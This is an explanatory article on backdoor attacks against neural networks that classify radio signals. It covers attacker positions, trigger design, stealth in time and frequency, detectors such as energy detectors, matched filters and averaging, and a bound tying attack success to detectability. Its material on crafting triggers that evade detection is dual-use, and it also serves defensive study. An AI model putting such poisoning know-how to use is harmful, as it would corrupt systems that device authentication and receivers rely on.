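# Backdoor Triggers for Signal-Processing Neural Networks: Staying Effective and Hidden in Time and Frequency

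## How signal classifiers work and what a backdoor trigger is

A backdoor attack plants a hidden response in a neural network during training. The trained model classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but it outputs a class chosen by the attacker whenever an input contains a pattern called the trigger. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first such attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of the images used to train a classifier. In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) attacked a network that classifies radio signals, using a slight rotation of the signal as the trigger instead of a patch.

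A radio receiver processes a signal before passing it to the neural network, often converting a record of the wave over time into a representation of its frequencies. A trigger then exists in two forms. It has to work in the form the model takes as input and stay inconspicuous in both.

### Signals as complex numbers

A radio transmitter sends information by changing the amplitude and phase of a carrier, a fast sine wave at a fixed frequency. To recover those changes, the receiver multiplies the incoming voltage by a copy of the carrier, which yields the in-phase value I, and by a copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle, which yields the quadrature value Q. *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of PySDR, an online textbook on software-defined radio, represents the pair as one complex number, I + jQ, where j is the square root of −1. Its distance from zero, √(I² + Q²), is the amplitude of the wave at that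 instant, and its angle is the phase. For example, 0.7 − 0.4j represents an amplitude of about 0.81 and a phase of about −30 degrees. The receiver's output is a list of these complex numbers, called I/Q samples, with the carrier removed.

Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) is a simple way of putting data into such samples. The transmitter uses a phase of 0 degrees for one bit value and 180 degrees for the other. PySDR's *Digital Modulation* introduces the constellation, a plot with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis. Ideal BPSK samples fall on just two points of this plot, +1 and −1. Other schemes use four points, thirty-two points on a circle, or a square grid. In a received signal, noise spreads each point into a cloud, and the trip through the air rotates the whole constellation by some angle. A rotation of 30 degrees, for example, moves the BPSK points from ±1 to ±(0.87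 + 0.5j).

One can also describe the same samples by frequency. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) takes N samples x(0), …, x(N−1) and returns N complex numbers, one for each frequency k:

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−j2πkn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N−1

The formula compares the signal with a pure wave that completes k cycles over the recording by multiplying the two sample by sample and adding up the products. The total is large if the signal contains that wave; otherwise the products cancel. For example, with four samples, the steady signal 1, 1, 1, 1 gives the spectrum 4, 0, 0, 0, and the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 0, 0, 4, 0. A single click, 1, 0, 0, 0, gives 1, 1, 1, 1. A steady tone at one of these frequencies therefore produces one spike in the spectrum, while a click spreads evenly over every frequency. PySDR's *Frequency Domain* shows the same contrast for longer signals.

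The strengths in a spectrum carry no record of order. If one tone follows another, the same two spikes appear whichever came first. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) recovers the order by taking the DFT of successive short stretches:

S(m, k) = Σ w(n) · x(n + mH) · e^(−j2πkn/L), summed over n = 0, …, L−1

Here m numbers the stretch, L is its length in samples, H is the step from one stretch to the next, and w is a weighting that usually fades out the edges of each stretch. The spectrogram is the magnitude |S(m, k)|, often on a logarithmic scale, plotted with time on one axis and frequency on the other. It leaves out the phase of S.

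### Two tasks and two kinds of input

A modulation classifier takes a short stretch of signal and identifies the scheme used to carry its data. The public dataset that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used is typical. Each example has 128 I/Q samples and uses one of eleven schemes, some digital like BPSK and some analogue like FM. The noise ranges from slight to a hundred times the power of the signal, so no classifier does well across the whole set, even without an attack. A receiver might use such a classifier to decide how to decode a signal, or to admit one permitted waveform and reject the rest.

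RF fingerprinting identifies which device sent a signal. No two transmitters have identical analogue circuits, and the small imperfections alter everything a device sends without impairing its function. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the technique as a way of authenticating devices that is harder to fool than conventional methods. A fingerprint only slightly distorts a constellation that many devices share, so it is a smaller difference to detect than a change of modulation, which rearranges the constellation.

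For either task, the designer can feed the network raw I/Q samples or a spectrogram. Ordinary network layers take real numbers, so raw samples are usually arranged in a grid with two rows, one for I and one for Q. Zhao and colleagues used 2 × 256 values per example. For spectrograms, they kept a similar convolutional network (a network that slides small learned filters over its input) and changed the input layer to fit. In their scenario, the user of the data chooses between the two formats after the attacker has acted.

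### What makes a change a backdoor

Write f for a classifier trained on honest data, f_b for the backdoored one, x for a clean input, x* for the same input with the trigger and y_t for the target class, the class that the attacker wants. Zhao and colleagues put the ideal backdoor into two conditions:

f_b(x) = f(x), and f_b(x*) = y_t ≠ f(x*)

On clean inputs, the backdoored model gives the same output as the clean model, which was trained without the backdoor. On triggered inputs, it outputs the target class, y_t. The final inequality requires that the clean model *not* output y_t on the same triggered input. If it did, the pattern would cause that output without backdoor training, which would make it an adversarial perturbation.

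The other main way to fool a classifier is what NIST calls evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training alone and modifies an input at test time so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Typically the attacker computes the change for each input, over many steps, from the model's gradients, which measure how the output changes as the input changes. A backdoor attacker has little to compute at the time of use, but NIST notes that backdoors are the only class of attack in the literature that requires control of both training and use. A fixed pattern is not enough to identify a backdoor, because some adversarial perturbations are universal and work on almost any input. To tell the two apart, one can run the triggered inputs through a cleanly trained model, which a backdoor trigger should not fool.

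Attack success rate (ASR) measures the second condition as the share of triggered inputs that the backdoored model assigns to the target class. The count should exclude inputs that already belong to that class, as Davaslioglu and Sagduyu do. Even with these inputs excluded, ASR needs a baseline, because in a two-class task with enough noise that the model is guessing, a model with no backdoor would also assign about half of the triggered inputs to the target class.

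To check the first condition, researchers compare the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, called clean accuracy, with an honest model's accuracy on the same inputs. This test is looser than the equation, because two models can both be right 80 per cent of the time and still disagree on many individual signals.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples to which the attacker adds the trigger. The attacker usually also changes the labels of those examples to the target class, so that the network learns to link the trigger to that class. A clean-label attack leaves the labels unchanged, which makes it harder to detect by checking whether labels match the data, but also harder to carry out. Tang, Zhao and colleagues, in *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger* (2024), explain this difficulty using BPSK, whose two clusters are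 so easy to learn that the network is unlikely to learn a faint trigger as well. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they suit cases where someone else labels the data.

### Three positions for the attacker

How freely an attacker can shape a trigger depends on where in the supply of data and models the attacker sits.

The weakest attacker can change only some of the training data. Zhao and colleagues (2024) study such an attacker, who tampers with I/Q recordings that a user has stored in the cloud. The user then chooses the architecture, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and whether to convert the recordings to spectrograms. The attacker must therefore fix the trigger before training, without gradients from the user's model or knowledge of its input format. Zhao and colleagues partly get around this by training a substitute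 model on the poisoned subset and finding which stretch of the signal influences it most. They assume the same stretch will influence the user's model, because the fingerprint comes from the device and not from the neural network. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, argue that even editing a stored dataset is often impractical, since monitoring may catch the intruder and the stored values may be normalised. Their attacker alters the signal before it is sent, so the trigger must also survive transmission and processing by the receiver.

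An attacker who controls the training can do far more. Tang and colleagues consider a developer who rents computing power and hands over the data and model design to the service, where a dishonest employee tampers with the training. The employee can adjust the trigger and the network's weights together, step by step, with a penalty in the loss that keeps the trigger small. Here "clean-label" means only that the labels in the dataset stay unchanged, since the employee rewrites the loss so that training pushes triggered examples away from those labels. The main check on this attacker is the developer's private test set, so the network must stay accurate on clean inputs. Tang and colleagues also assume that, when the network is in use, malware on the receiver writes the trigger directly into the received samples. Because this trigger is never sent over the air, its success is weak evidence that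 a transmitted trigger would work.

The third attacker supplies a pre-trained model, a general feature extractor that others download and complete with a small classifier of their own. In *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who retrains a clean model of this kind and republishes it as an improved version. The attacker controls all the weights but does not know the victim's data, labels or radio protocol, and the victim may retrain several layers on clean data before using the model. Without a final classifier to supply gradients, tuning the trigger to the task is close to impossible, so the paper uses fixed patterns of random noise. The attacker's retraining ties each pattern to its own preset output of the feature extractor.

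This attacker also cannot choose a target class in advance, because the classes do not exist yet. The formal goal in the 2025 paper is therefore weaker than the two conditions above: the model should misclassify triggered inputs, and different triggers should lead to as many different classes as possible. The poisoning rate is now a share of the attacker's own substitute data, so it is not comparable to a rate measured on a victim's training set.

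### Four demands on one trigger

Let T stand for whatever processing lies between the raw samples and the model. For a network that takes raw I/Q with no further preparation, T does nothing. For a spectrogram network it includes the STFT. A successful trigger then has to meet four demands:

- The model responds to it: f_b(T(x*)) = y_t.
- Clean accuracy holds: on inputs without the trigger, f_b does about as well as f.
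- It is hard to see in the waveform, that is, in x* before any transformation.
- It is hard to see after transformation, in the spectrum or spectrogram of x*.

People seldom look at raw samples, so "hard to see" always means hard for some stated detector to detect. Each requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a loud burst is easy for a network to learn, and an unchanged signal is perfectly hidden. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues required only that the trigger be effective in both the time and frequency domains. By 2025, the trigger was also required to be stealthy in both.

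The rotation trigger from 2019 shows that a trigger can be hidden without being effective. It multiplies every sample by the same complex number of length one. That number passes through the STFT as a common factor, and taking the magnitude removes it, so the rotated signal has the same spectrogram as the original. This hides the trigger completely in the spectrogram, but it also means that a network that takes spectrograms as input cannot respond to it, although one that takes raw I/Q samples can.

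### Why an image patch does not carry over

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, observe that most of the backdoor threats under study come from other fields, such as computer vision. The classic trigger in computer vision is a small block of pixels in a corner of the image. A 2 × 256 grid of I/Q values resembles an image only two pixels high, and an attacker could overwrite a few of its columns in the same way.

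The resemblance is misleading, though, because the two rows of the grid hold the real and imaginary parts of each complex sample, and changing one without regard to the other shifts both amplitude and phase. There is also no position where a fixed value is sure to go unnoticed. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with two recordings in 32PSK, a scheme with thirty-two phases around a circle. They replace the first sample of each recording with the same value. Because the recordings carry different data, their points are laid out differently, and a value that blends into one may stand out in the other. Tang and colleagues add that many receivers discard values too far from those the scheme allows. Wi-Fi and LoRa signals also open with a preamble, a known sequence that helps the receiver lock on to the signal, so an arbitrary value in the middle of it is an obvious anomaly.

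A signal classifier may also work on a transformed version of its input, such as a spectrogram, whereas an image classifier usually works on much the same pixels that the attacker edited. Overwriting a few I/Q samples creates a click, which spreads over the whole spectrum, so a change confined to a small block of the grid may show up as a stripe across every frequency in the spectrogram.

The patch can still work as a trigger. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues disturbed the first eight I/Q samples in the manner of the 2017 image attack, and the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90 per cent on every Wi-Fi dataset and model they tried, including with spectrograms. They had cautioned that triggers made for images might not be effective on radio signals. However, the patch was poorly concealed because it was so large in the waveform that the rest of the signal looked small beside it.

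## What signal theory says about hiding in time and in frequency

Zhao and colleagues' eight-sample patch worked as a trigger, but its amplitude was much larger than that of the rest of the waveform. The obvious remedy is a smaller change, and some attack papers measure stealth only by size, as the distance between the clean input and the triggered one. But a change has the same size in the samples as in the spectrum, so this measure can't show whether a trigger is better hidden in one domain than in the other.

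### A change has the same size in both domains

Let d = x* − x be the change that a trigger makes to a recording of N samples. The energy of d is the sum of its squared magnitudes, Σ|d(n)|², and its l2 norm, ‖d‖, is the square root of the energy.

The DFT as defined earlier needs rescaling before one can compare energies. The signal 1, 1, 1, 1 has energy 4, while its spectrum 4, 0, 0, 0 has energy 16, which is N times as much. Dividing the transform by √N removes the factor and gives the orthonormal DFT:

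D(k) = (1/√N) Σ d(n) · e^(−j2πkn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N−1

The example spectrum becomes 2, 0, 0, 0, with energy 4. To see that the energies always agree, write |D(k)|² as D(k) times its complex conjugate and add up over all k:

Σ_k |D(k)|² = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_m d(n) · conj(d(m)) · Σ_k e^(−j2πk(n−m)/N)

The last sum adds N points on the unit circle. If n = m, every point is 1 and the sum is N. If n ≠ m, the points lie evenly around the circle and cancel. Only the terms with n = m survive, which leaves Parseval's identity:

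Σ|D(k)|² = Σ|d(n)|²

The DFT is linear, so D is also the difference between the triggered and clean spectra. The l2 distance between the two recordings therefore equals the l2 distance between their spectra.

*LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) proves this equality for the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the DFT built from real cosines. The paper's attack on image classifiers uses the DCT, and its theorem is that ‖DCT(x_c) − DCT(x_bd)‖ = ‖x_c − x_bd‖ for a clean image x_c and its poisoned version x_bd. The proof needs only that the DCT, suitably scaled, is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that its transpose undoes it. One line of the printed proof mistakenly sets a norm equal to its own square, but taking the square root fixes the error. The orthonormal DFT has the corresponding property for complex numbers, so the same result holds for the DFT of I/Q samples.

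Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that "the restriction in one domain naturally guarantees the stealthiness in the other". Their group had already relied on the equality in an earlier attack, *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which penalises only the distance in frequency, on the ground that the distance in pixels is the same.

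The conclusion is correct if "stealthiness" means l2 size, but it does not follow if the word means being hard to notice. For example, some of the older triggers in Qiao and colleagues' own opening figure barely alter the picture but leave plain marks in the spectrum, although each has the same l2 size in both.

The gap is even wider for the rotation trigger that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used. Rotating every sample by 30 degrees produces a change with about 27 per cent of the signal's energy, since |e^(j30°) − 1|² is about 0.27. By Parseval's identity, the change in the complex spectrum has the same share of the energy, yet the spectrogram stays the same.

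### The same energy in different shapes

A detector responds to how much of a trigger's change to the signal falls in one place compared with what is normally there. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result.

Suppose a signal consists of 1,024 complex samples of white noise with an average power of 1. White noise has the same average power at every frequency, so each of the 1,024 bins (the frequencies of the orthonormal DFT) also has an average power of 1. The attacker may add a trigger with a total energy of 10.24, which is 1 per cent of the noise energy.

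Suppose the attacker puts all of this energy into a steady tone at one of the bin frequencies. The tone has an amplitude of 0.1 and a power of 0.01 in each sample, far below the noise. In the spectrum, the contributions from all 1,024 samples add up in a single bin, giving an amplitude of 1,024 × 0.1 / √1,024 = 3.2 and a power of 10.24, about ten times the noise power in that bin.

By contrast, a pulse in a single sample stands out in time but not in frequency. With an amplitude of 3.2, it has ten times the noise power at that instant, but it adds only 0.01 to the power in each frequency bin. The attacker can also choose a fixed sequence of random-looking values with an average power of 0.01. Its spectrum also looks random, so it adds about 1 per cent to the power everywhere in both domains.

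A trigger can stay below the noise in both time and frequency and still stand out in a spectrogram. The fourth shape, a tone of amplitude 0.4 that lasts only 64 samples, is an example. Its power is 0.16 in each sample it touches and at most 0.64 in any bin of the full spectrum. But if a spectrogram uses 64-sample windows and one of them lines up with the burst, all of the tone's energy falls into one cell. The table gives the trigger's peak power, with the clean noise at 1 throughout.

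| Trigger of energy 10.24 | One sample | One bin of the full spectrum | One cell of a 64-sample spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 0.01 | 10.24 | 0.64 |
| Single pulse | 10.24 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Noise-like sequence (average) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 64-sample tone burst | 0.16 | 0.64 | 10.24 |

A tone with ten times the noise power in its bin is only borderline detectable by someone who does not know which bin to check. Noise fluctuates, and the tallest of 1,024 clean bins averages about 7.5 times the mean noise power. A threshold that only 1 per cent of clean recordings exceed in any bin has to be about 11.5 times the mean, and the tone crosses it about 43 per cent of the time. A tone with twice the energy would cross it about 95 per cent of the time.

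### No trigger is compact in both domains

The table has no row with one occupied sample and one occupied bin. Donoho and Stark (1989), in *Uncertainty principles and signal recovery*, showed that no such signal exists. If a nonzero signal of length N has a nonzero samples and b nonzero bins, then

a · b ≥ N

*The uncertainty principle* (Wigderson and Wigderson, 2020) gives a short proof. Every entry of the orthonormal DFT matrix has magnitude 1/√N, so the largest bin magnitude is at most the sum of the sample magnitudes divided by √N. The number of nonzero terms in that sum is a, so max|D| ≤ (a/√N) · max|d|. The entries of the inverse matrix have the same magnitude and D has b nonzero bins, so max|d| ≤ (b/√N) · max|D|. Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling the maxima gives 1 ≤ ab/N.

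A trigger that changes 8 samples out of 1,024 must therefore occupy at least 128 bins. Eight equal spikes spaced 128 samples apart reach this minimum, with energy in every eighth bin. Donoho and Stark found that the only signals to reach the bound are evenly spaced combs of this kind, up to scaling, a shift in time and a shift in frequency (reported in Nicola, 2022, *The uncertainty principle for the short-time Fourier transform on finite cyclic groups*).

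A patch of eight adjacent samples occupies far more frequency bins, at least 1,017 of the 1,024. Its spectrum is, apart from a phase factor, a polynomial of degree at most seven in e^(−j2πk/N), which has at most seven zeros. By the same argument, Zhao and colleagues' patch, with eight samples out of 256, changed the complex spectrum in at least 249 of 256 bins.

Combs also depend on N having suitable divisors. Nicola cites a result by Terence Tao that if N is prime, the sum a + b is at least N + 1. In a recording of 1,021 samples, which is a prime number, changing any eight samples would therefore alter at least 1,014 bins. *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions* (Candès and Romberg, 2004) shows a similar limit for recordings of any length. For most pairs of a set of samples and a set of bins, no signal can be confined to both unless the sets together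 make up a large share of N, and that share shrinks only as 1/√(log N). *Uncertainty Principles on Finite Abelian Groups, Restriction Theory, and Applications* (2023) also improves the original bound under added conditions on the signal.

Counting nonzero values is a crude measure because a bin with almost no energy counts as much as one with a lot. *A survey of uncertainty principles and some signal processing applications* (2012) gives Donoho and Stark's uncertainty principle for continuous signals that are only nearly confined in time and frequency. If a share ε_T of the signal's norm lies outside a set of times of total length |T|, and a share ε_F lies outside a set of frequencies of total width |F|, then |T| · |F| ≥ (1 − (ε_T + ε_F))². Allowing a tenth of the norm to lie outside each set lowers the minimum product only from 1 to 0.64.

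*Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery* (Riegler and Bölcskei, 2018) gives a bound for sampled signals that is more useful for judging triggers. A signal confined to Q bins has at most PQ/N of its energy in any P samples, and the same holds with samples and bins exchanged. A trigger of energy E that lasts for P samples therefore adds at most E · P/N to any bin. At an energy of 10.24, an eight-sample trigger can add at most 0.08 to a bin, and the 64-sample burst in the table reaches its limit of 0.64.

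A similar limit applies to the spectrogram. Nicola considers an STFT that moves one sample at a time and has N × N cells, and gives a short proof that any nonzero signal fills at least N of them. A version of Parseval's identity fixes the total energy over all the cells, and no single cell can hold more than 1/N of it. Which signals come close to this minimum depends on the window. *Discrete uncertainty principles and sparse signal processing* describes the same constraint as a choice that STFT users must make between resolution in time and resolution in frequency.

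A trigger can be hidden in both time and frequency despite these bounds. The bounds prevent it from being confined to a few samples and a few frequencies at once, but hiding depends on low amplitude. The noise-like sequence has low amplitude in both domains because its energy is spread over all samples and frequencies. The bounds do constrain an attacker who can alter only a few samples, or whose stealth measure counts altered samples. That attacker's trigger must spread across the spectrum, and it needs a large amplitude in the waveform to carry much energy.

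### What the detector knows

The noise-like trigger is hard to find by looking for an unusually large time sample or frequency bin. Comparing two standard detectors shows how much its detectability depends on what the observer knows.

An energy detector adds up the power of the whole recording and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Energy detection of unknown deterministic signals*, Urkowitz (1967) derived the distribution of this total for white Gaussian noise. The energy of noise alone follows a chi-square distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared Gaussian values), and adding a signal makes the distribution noncentral, which raises its mean. Both distributions have degrees of freedom equal to twice the product of duration and bandwidth, which is 2,048 for 1,024 complex samples.

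In the worked example, the energy of the clean noise has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of √1,024 = 32. The trigger raises the mean by 10.24, or about 0.3 standard deviations. With a threshold that allows 1 per cent false alarms, the detector would catch the trigger only about 2.3 per cent of the time. By Parseval's identity, the result is the same whether the detector sums energy over time samples or frequency bins. The trigger's shape does not matter either, because a tone, a pulse and a noise-like sequence of equal energy all raise the total by the same amount on average.

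A matched filter detects a known pattern. It multiplies the recording, sample by sample, by the conjugate of the pattern and adds up the products, so that the pattern's contributions reinforce each other while the noise partly cancels. Lecture slides from Graz University of Technology derive this correlation as the Neyman–Pearson detector for a known signal in white Gaussian noise, meaning that no other detector with the same false alarm rate finds the signal more often. The trigger shifts the filter's output by √(2E) standard deviations, where E is the trigger's energy in units of the noise power. At an energy of 10.24, the shift is about 4.5 standard deviations, and the filter detects the trigger 98.6 per cent of the time at the same 1 per cent false alarm rate.

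The gap between the energy detector and the matched filter grows with the recording length N. The energy detector's shift is E/√N, so spreading the same trigger energy over a longer recording hides the trigger better from that detector, but the matched filter's shift does not depend on N.

Each bin of the DFT is a correlation with a pure tone, so a spectrum display is in effect a bank of 1,024 matched filters, one for each tone. A tone therefore stands out in the display, while a pattern that resembles none of the tones does not. A trigger made from a chirp, a tone whose frequency climbs steadily, can be flat in both time and frequency, with amplitude 0.1 in every sample and every bin. However, multiplying the recording by the reverse chirp turns the trigger into a steady tone with a power of 10.24 in one bin, while the noise stays white.

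Other detectors fall between these two, with only partial information about the trigger. Transmission through the air rotates a signal by an unknown angle, but a detector given the pattern without the angle would still catch the trigger about 95 per cent of the time. Detection falls further when the pattern's starting point is unknown, and the TU Graz slides describe the plain matched filter as unsuitable for signals with an unknown arrival time. Searching over 1,024 possible starting points raises the threshold just as the search over 1,024 bins did, and detection drops to roughly the same 43 per cent.

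The energy detector works less well when the noise level is uncertain, since a 1 per cent rise in power is only 0.04 decibels and is easily missed. Urkowitz's analysis assumes the noise level is known. Banta's *Energy Detection of Unknown Deterministic Signals in the Presence of Jamming* (1978) extends it to an unknown level by comparing the recording with a separate reference containing only noise. If the reference is as long as the recording, its own fluctuations reduce the shift from 0.32 to about 0.23 standard deviations.

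The energy detector remains the usual starting point. *Analysis of energy based signal detection*, a thesis on detecting known and unknown signals, attributes its popularity to simplicity and good performance. However, MathWorks' software documentation page *Detection of Unknown Signals* uses it as a baseline that can hardly find a weak signal at a low false alarm rate, then improves on it by adding knowledge of the signal. A defender looking for a backdoor trigger lacks this knowledge because the attacker has chosen the pattern and keeps it secret.

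### Real signals are not white noise

White noise is the attacker's best case in one respect, because it has no quiet regions where a faint change would show. Radio signals have many quiet regions because a transmitter usually keeps most of its power within an assigned band, which may leave parts of the recorded spectrum with little besides receiver noise.

Suppose that half of the 1,024 bins carry the signal, with an average power of 1.99 each, and the other half hold noise with a power of 0.01, so the overall average is still 1. The noise-like trigger adds 0.01 to every bin, which is negligible inside the band but doubles the power outside it. The trigger shifts the output of an energy detector by about 0.2 standard deviations if the detector covers all the bins, and by about 23 if it covers only the quiet half.

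A detector can make use of this by giving more weight to the quiet frequencies. Urkowitz (1969), in *Energy Detection of a Random Process in Colored Gaussian Noise*, uses the name "filtered energy detector" for the optimal receiver when the noise is stronger at some frequencies than at others and the signal sought is itself random. For a known pattern, the matched filter's shift becomes

√(2 Σ |D(k)|² / S(k))

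where S(k) is the normal power in bin k. Each part of the trigger counts in proportion to how far it rises above its surroundings, which makes "concentration against the background" exact for Gaussian backgrounds. The formula also shows the attacker's best reply, which is to give the trigger the same spectral shape as the signal. If all the energy of 10.24 goes inside the occupied band, the shift is 3.2 standard deviations, less than the 4.5 in white noise.

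The samples also have structure. BPSK samples lie near two constellation points, and many modulation schemes keep the amplitude nearly constant, so a pulse that would pass for a peak in noise stands out in these signals. A detector that knows the scheme can decide which point each sample belongs to, subtract that point and examine the remainder. If the receiver noise has a hundredth of the signal's power, the noise-like trigger doubles the power of the remainder. This shifts the output of an energy detector by 32 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 without the subtraction. The defender can also subtract the repeated preamble of a Wi-Fi or LoRa signal, because it is known.

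These figures depend heavily on the noise. Noise levels in the public modulation dataset vary so much that the same trigger can be obvious in one recording and undetectable in another.

### Averaging exposes a fixed trigger

A defender who has many recordings with the same trigger can detect it without knowing its shape. Averaging M recordings sample by sample reduces the noise power to 1/M and leaves the trigger unchanged. In the worked example, the trigger shifts the output of an energy detector applied to the average by 0.32 × M standard deviations, or 3.2 for ten recordings. With a hundred recordings, the trigger and the remaining noise have equal power. The defender can also use the average as an estimate of the trigger and build a matched filter from it.

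In a poisoned training set, only a share p of the recordings contains the trigger. The average contains p times the pattern, and the shift falls to 0.32 × p² × M. With one recording in ten poisoned, the shift reaches 3.2 standard deviations after a thousand recordings. An attacker who changes labels makes the trigger easier to detect, because the poisoned examples gather in the target class. With eleven classes of equal size, poisoning 1 per cent of the training set leaves about a tenth of the target class poisoned.

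The method works only if the trigger has the same position and phase in every recording and the clean content cancels. Random data with random phases cancel, but a shared preamble may not, so the defender would need trusted recordings for comparison. If each recording has its own random phase rotation, the trigger also cancels.

Averaging power instead of samples avoids this problem because power does not depend on phase, but it requires more recordings. If every recording contains a trigger, the average energy over M recordings shifts by 0.32 × √M standard deviations, so a shift of 3.2 standard deviations takes a hundred recordings. The method works even if the attacker uses a different pattern each time, provided the defender knows the normal power to well within 1 per cent.

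Liu and colleagues made a measurement of this kind on images, whose frequency content normally falls off at a regular rate. They fitted the slope of that fall for 1,000 randomly chosen images, and the average was −1.89 for clean images and −1.82 with their trigger. The slope varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the trigger shifts a single image by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. For the averages of two separate sets of 1,000 images, however, the difference is about four standard errors. Liu and colleagues call the slope a feasible indicator for distinguishing poisoned data, which their figures support for large batches of images but hardly at all for single images.

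### The model is itself a detector

The backdoored model is itself a detector that always responds to the trigger, and its success limits how well any trigger can hide. This limit applies even if an attacker varies the trigger to try to defeat averaging and keeps it secret to try to defeat matched filters.

Let P be the distribution of clean inputs from outside the target class, and P* the distribution of the same inputs with the trigger added. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set A of inputs:

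TV(P, P*) = max over A of |P*(A) − P(A)|

A detector is defined by A, the set of inputs for which it raises an alarm. The total variation distance is therefore the largest gap any detector can achieve between its detection rate and its false alarm rate. It is 0 if no detector can do better than chance and 1 if some detector makes no errors.

Now take A to be the set of inputs that the backdoored model assigns to the target class. The probability of A under P* is the ASR. Its probability under P is the false activation rate, the share of clean non-target inputs that the model assigns to the target class anyway. The maximum cannot be smaller than the value for this particular set, so

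TV(P, P*) ≥ ASR − false activation rate

If an attack has an ASR of 95 per cent and a false activation rate of 2 per cent, the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and triggered inputs is at least 0.93. Some detector could therefore correctly classify at least 96.5 per cent of an equal mix of the two. The bound holds even if the trigger varies from input to input, because it applies to the whole distribution of triggered inputs.

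It also holds at every stage before the model, because the processing and the model together form a detector that works on raw samples with the same success and false activation rates. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same processing to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them. The inequality also covers random processing, such as channel noise, because it holds for each possible outcome of the noise and so for the average. A trigger that works on a spectrogram after transmission must therefore have been at least as distinguishable in the transmitted signal as in the spectrogram.

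For a fixed trigger in white Gaussian noise, the limit sets a minimum energy. The total variation distance is 2Φ(√(E/2)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and E is again the energy in units of the noise power. An energy of 10.24 gives a distance of 0.976. To reach the 0.93 in the example above, the trigger needs an energy of at least 6.6, whatever its shape and however well the attacker trains the model. Spread over 1,024 samples, that energy adds 0.6 per cent to the power and shifts an energy detector's output by 0.2 standard deviations. Over 128 samples, it adds 5 per cent and shifts the output by about 0.6 standard deviations.

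The same formula shows when a trigger is too weak to work. If the noise in the worked example were a hundred times stronger, the total variation distance would be 0.18, and no model could reach an ASR more than 18 percentage points above its false activation rate.

The limit does not give the defender a usable detector. An alarm that sounds whenever the model outputs the target class would also sound for genuine members of that class, and the defender may not know which class the attacker has chosen. A trigger cannot hide by making an input look exactly like a genuine member of the target class, because the second condition for a backdoor requires that a cleanly trained model f *not* assign the triggered input to that class. For an ideal backdoor, the set of inputs for which the backdoored model outputs y_t and the clean model does not contains every triggered input and no clean input of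 any class, so comparing the two models would be a perfect detector. An effective trigger can therefore hide only from detectors built without knowledge of it. In practice, however, the defender seldom has the clean model needed for this comparison.

A trigger can be easier to find in one domain than in the other, even though the limit on detection is the same in both. By the data-processing inequality, neither the complex DFT nor its inverse can increase the total variation distance, so the distance is the same in the waveform and the spectrum. For the tone of energy 10.24, the distance from clean noise is 0.976 in both. The tone is easier to find in the spectrum only because a simple detector that looks for the tallest value works well there. The right correlation can use the same evidence in the waveform. Taking magnitudes discards the phase and, like any lossy step, can lose evidence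 but not add it, though the result may still suit the detector better.

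## How each processing step changes a trigger

Taking magnitudes is one of several steps between the antenna and the network, and each can change a trigger. *Open Set RF Fingerprinting Identification* (2025) lists a typical order: synchronise, extract the preamble, correct the carrier frequency, normalise, compute the STFT and take 10·log10|S|². Extracting the preamble removes any trigger outside it.

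Systems normally apply the same processing steps in training and in use (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025, *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security*). If an attacker poisons stored recordings, the user therefore processes the poisoned examples too, and the network learns from whatever is left of the trigger. To defeat the trigger, a step has to remove it, bury it in the signal or change it differently in each recording, because the network can still learn a trigger that is reshaped the same way every time. The worked figures below are original calculations unless a source is named.

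### Filtering and resampling

A linear filter multiplies each frequency bin by a fixed number H(k), so it changes the trigger's spectrum from D(k) to H(k)·D(k). A low-pass filter keeps a tone inside its passband and removes one outside it, as it would an ultrasonic trigger in speech. A single-sample click has energy at every frequency, so it always loses some. If an ideal filter keeps half of the bins, the click loses half of its energy and three quarters of its peak power, because some of the remaining energy spreads to neighbouring samples.

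Filtering can also remove the evidence that exposes a trigger. In the earlier example, the noise-like trigger stood out in the quiet half of the spectrum. A filter that keeps only the occupied half lowers the matched filter's shift from about 32 standard deviations to 2.3. The network loses the same evidence, and in a Gaussian background the total variation distance falls to 0.74, so the ASR can be at most 74 percentage points above the false activation rate.

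Resampling changes the number of samples per second in a recording. Before keeping one sample in four, software normally applies a low-pass filter, which cuts a click's peak amplitude to about a quarter but preserves the amplitude of a tone inside the new frequency range. Without the filter, a click disappears unless it falls on one of the kept samples, and a tone outside the new range reappears at a false frequency.

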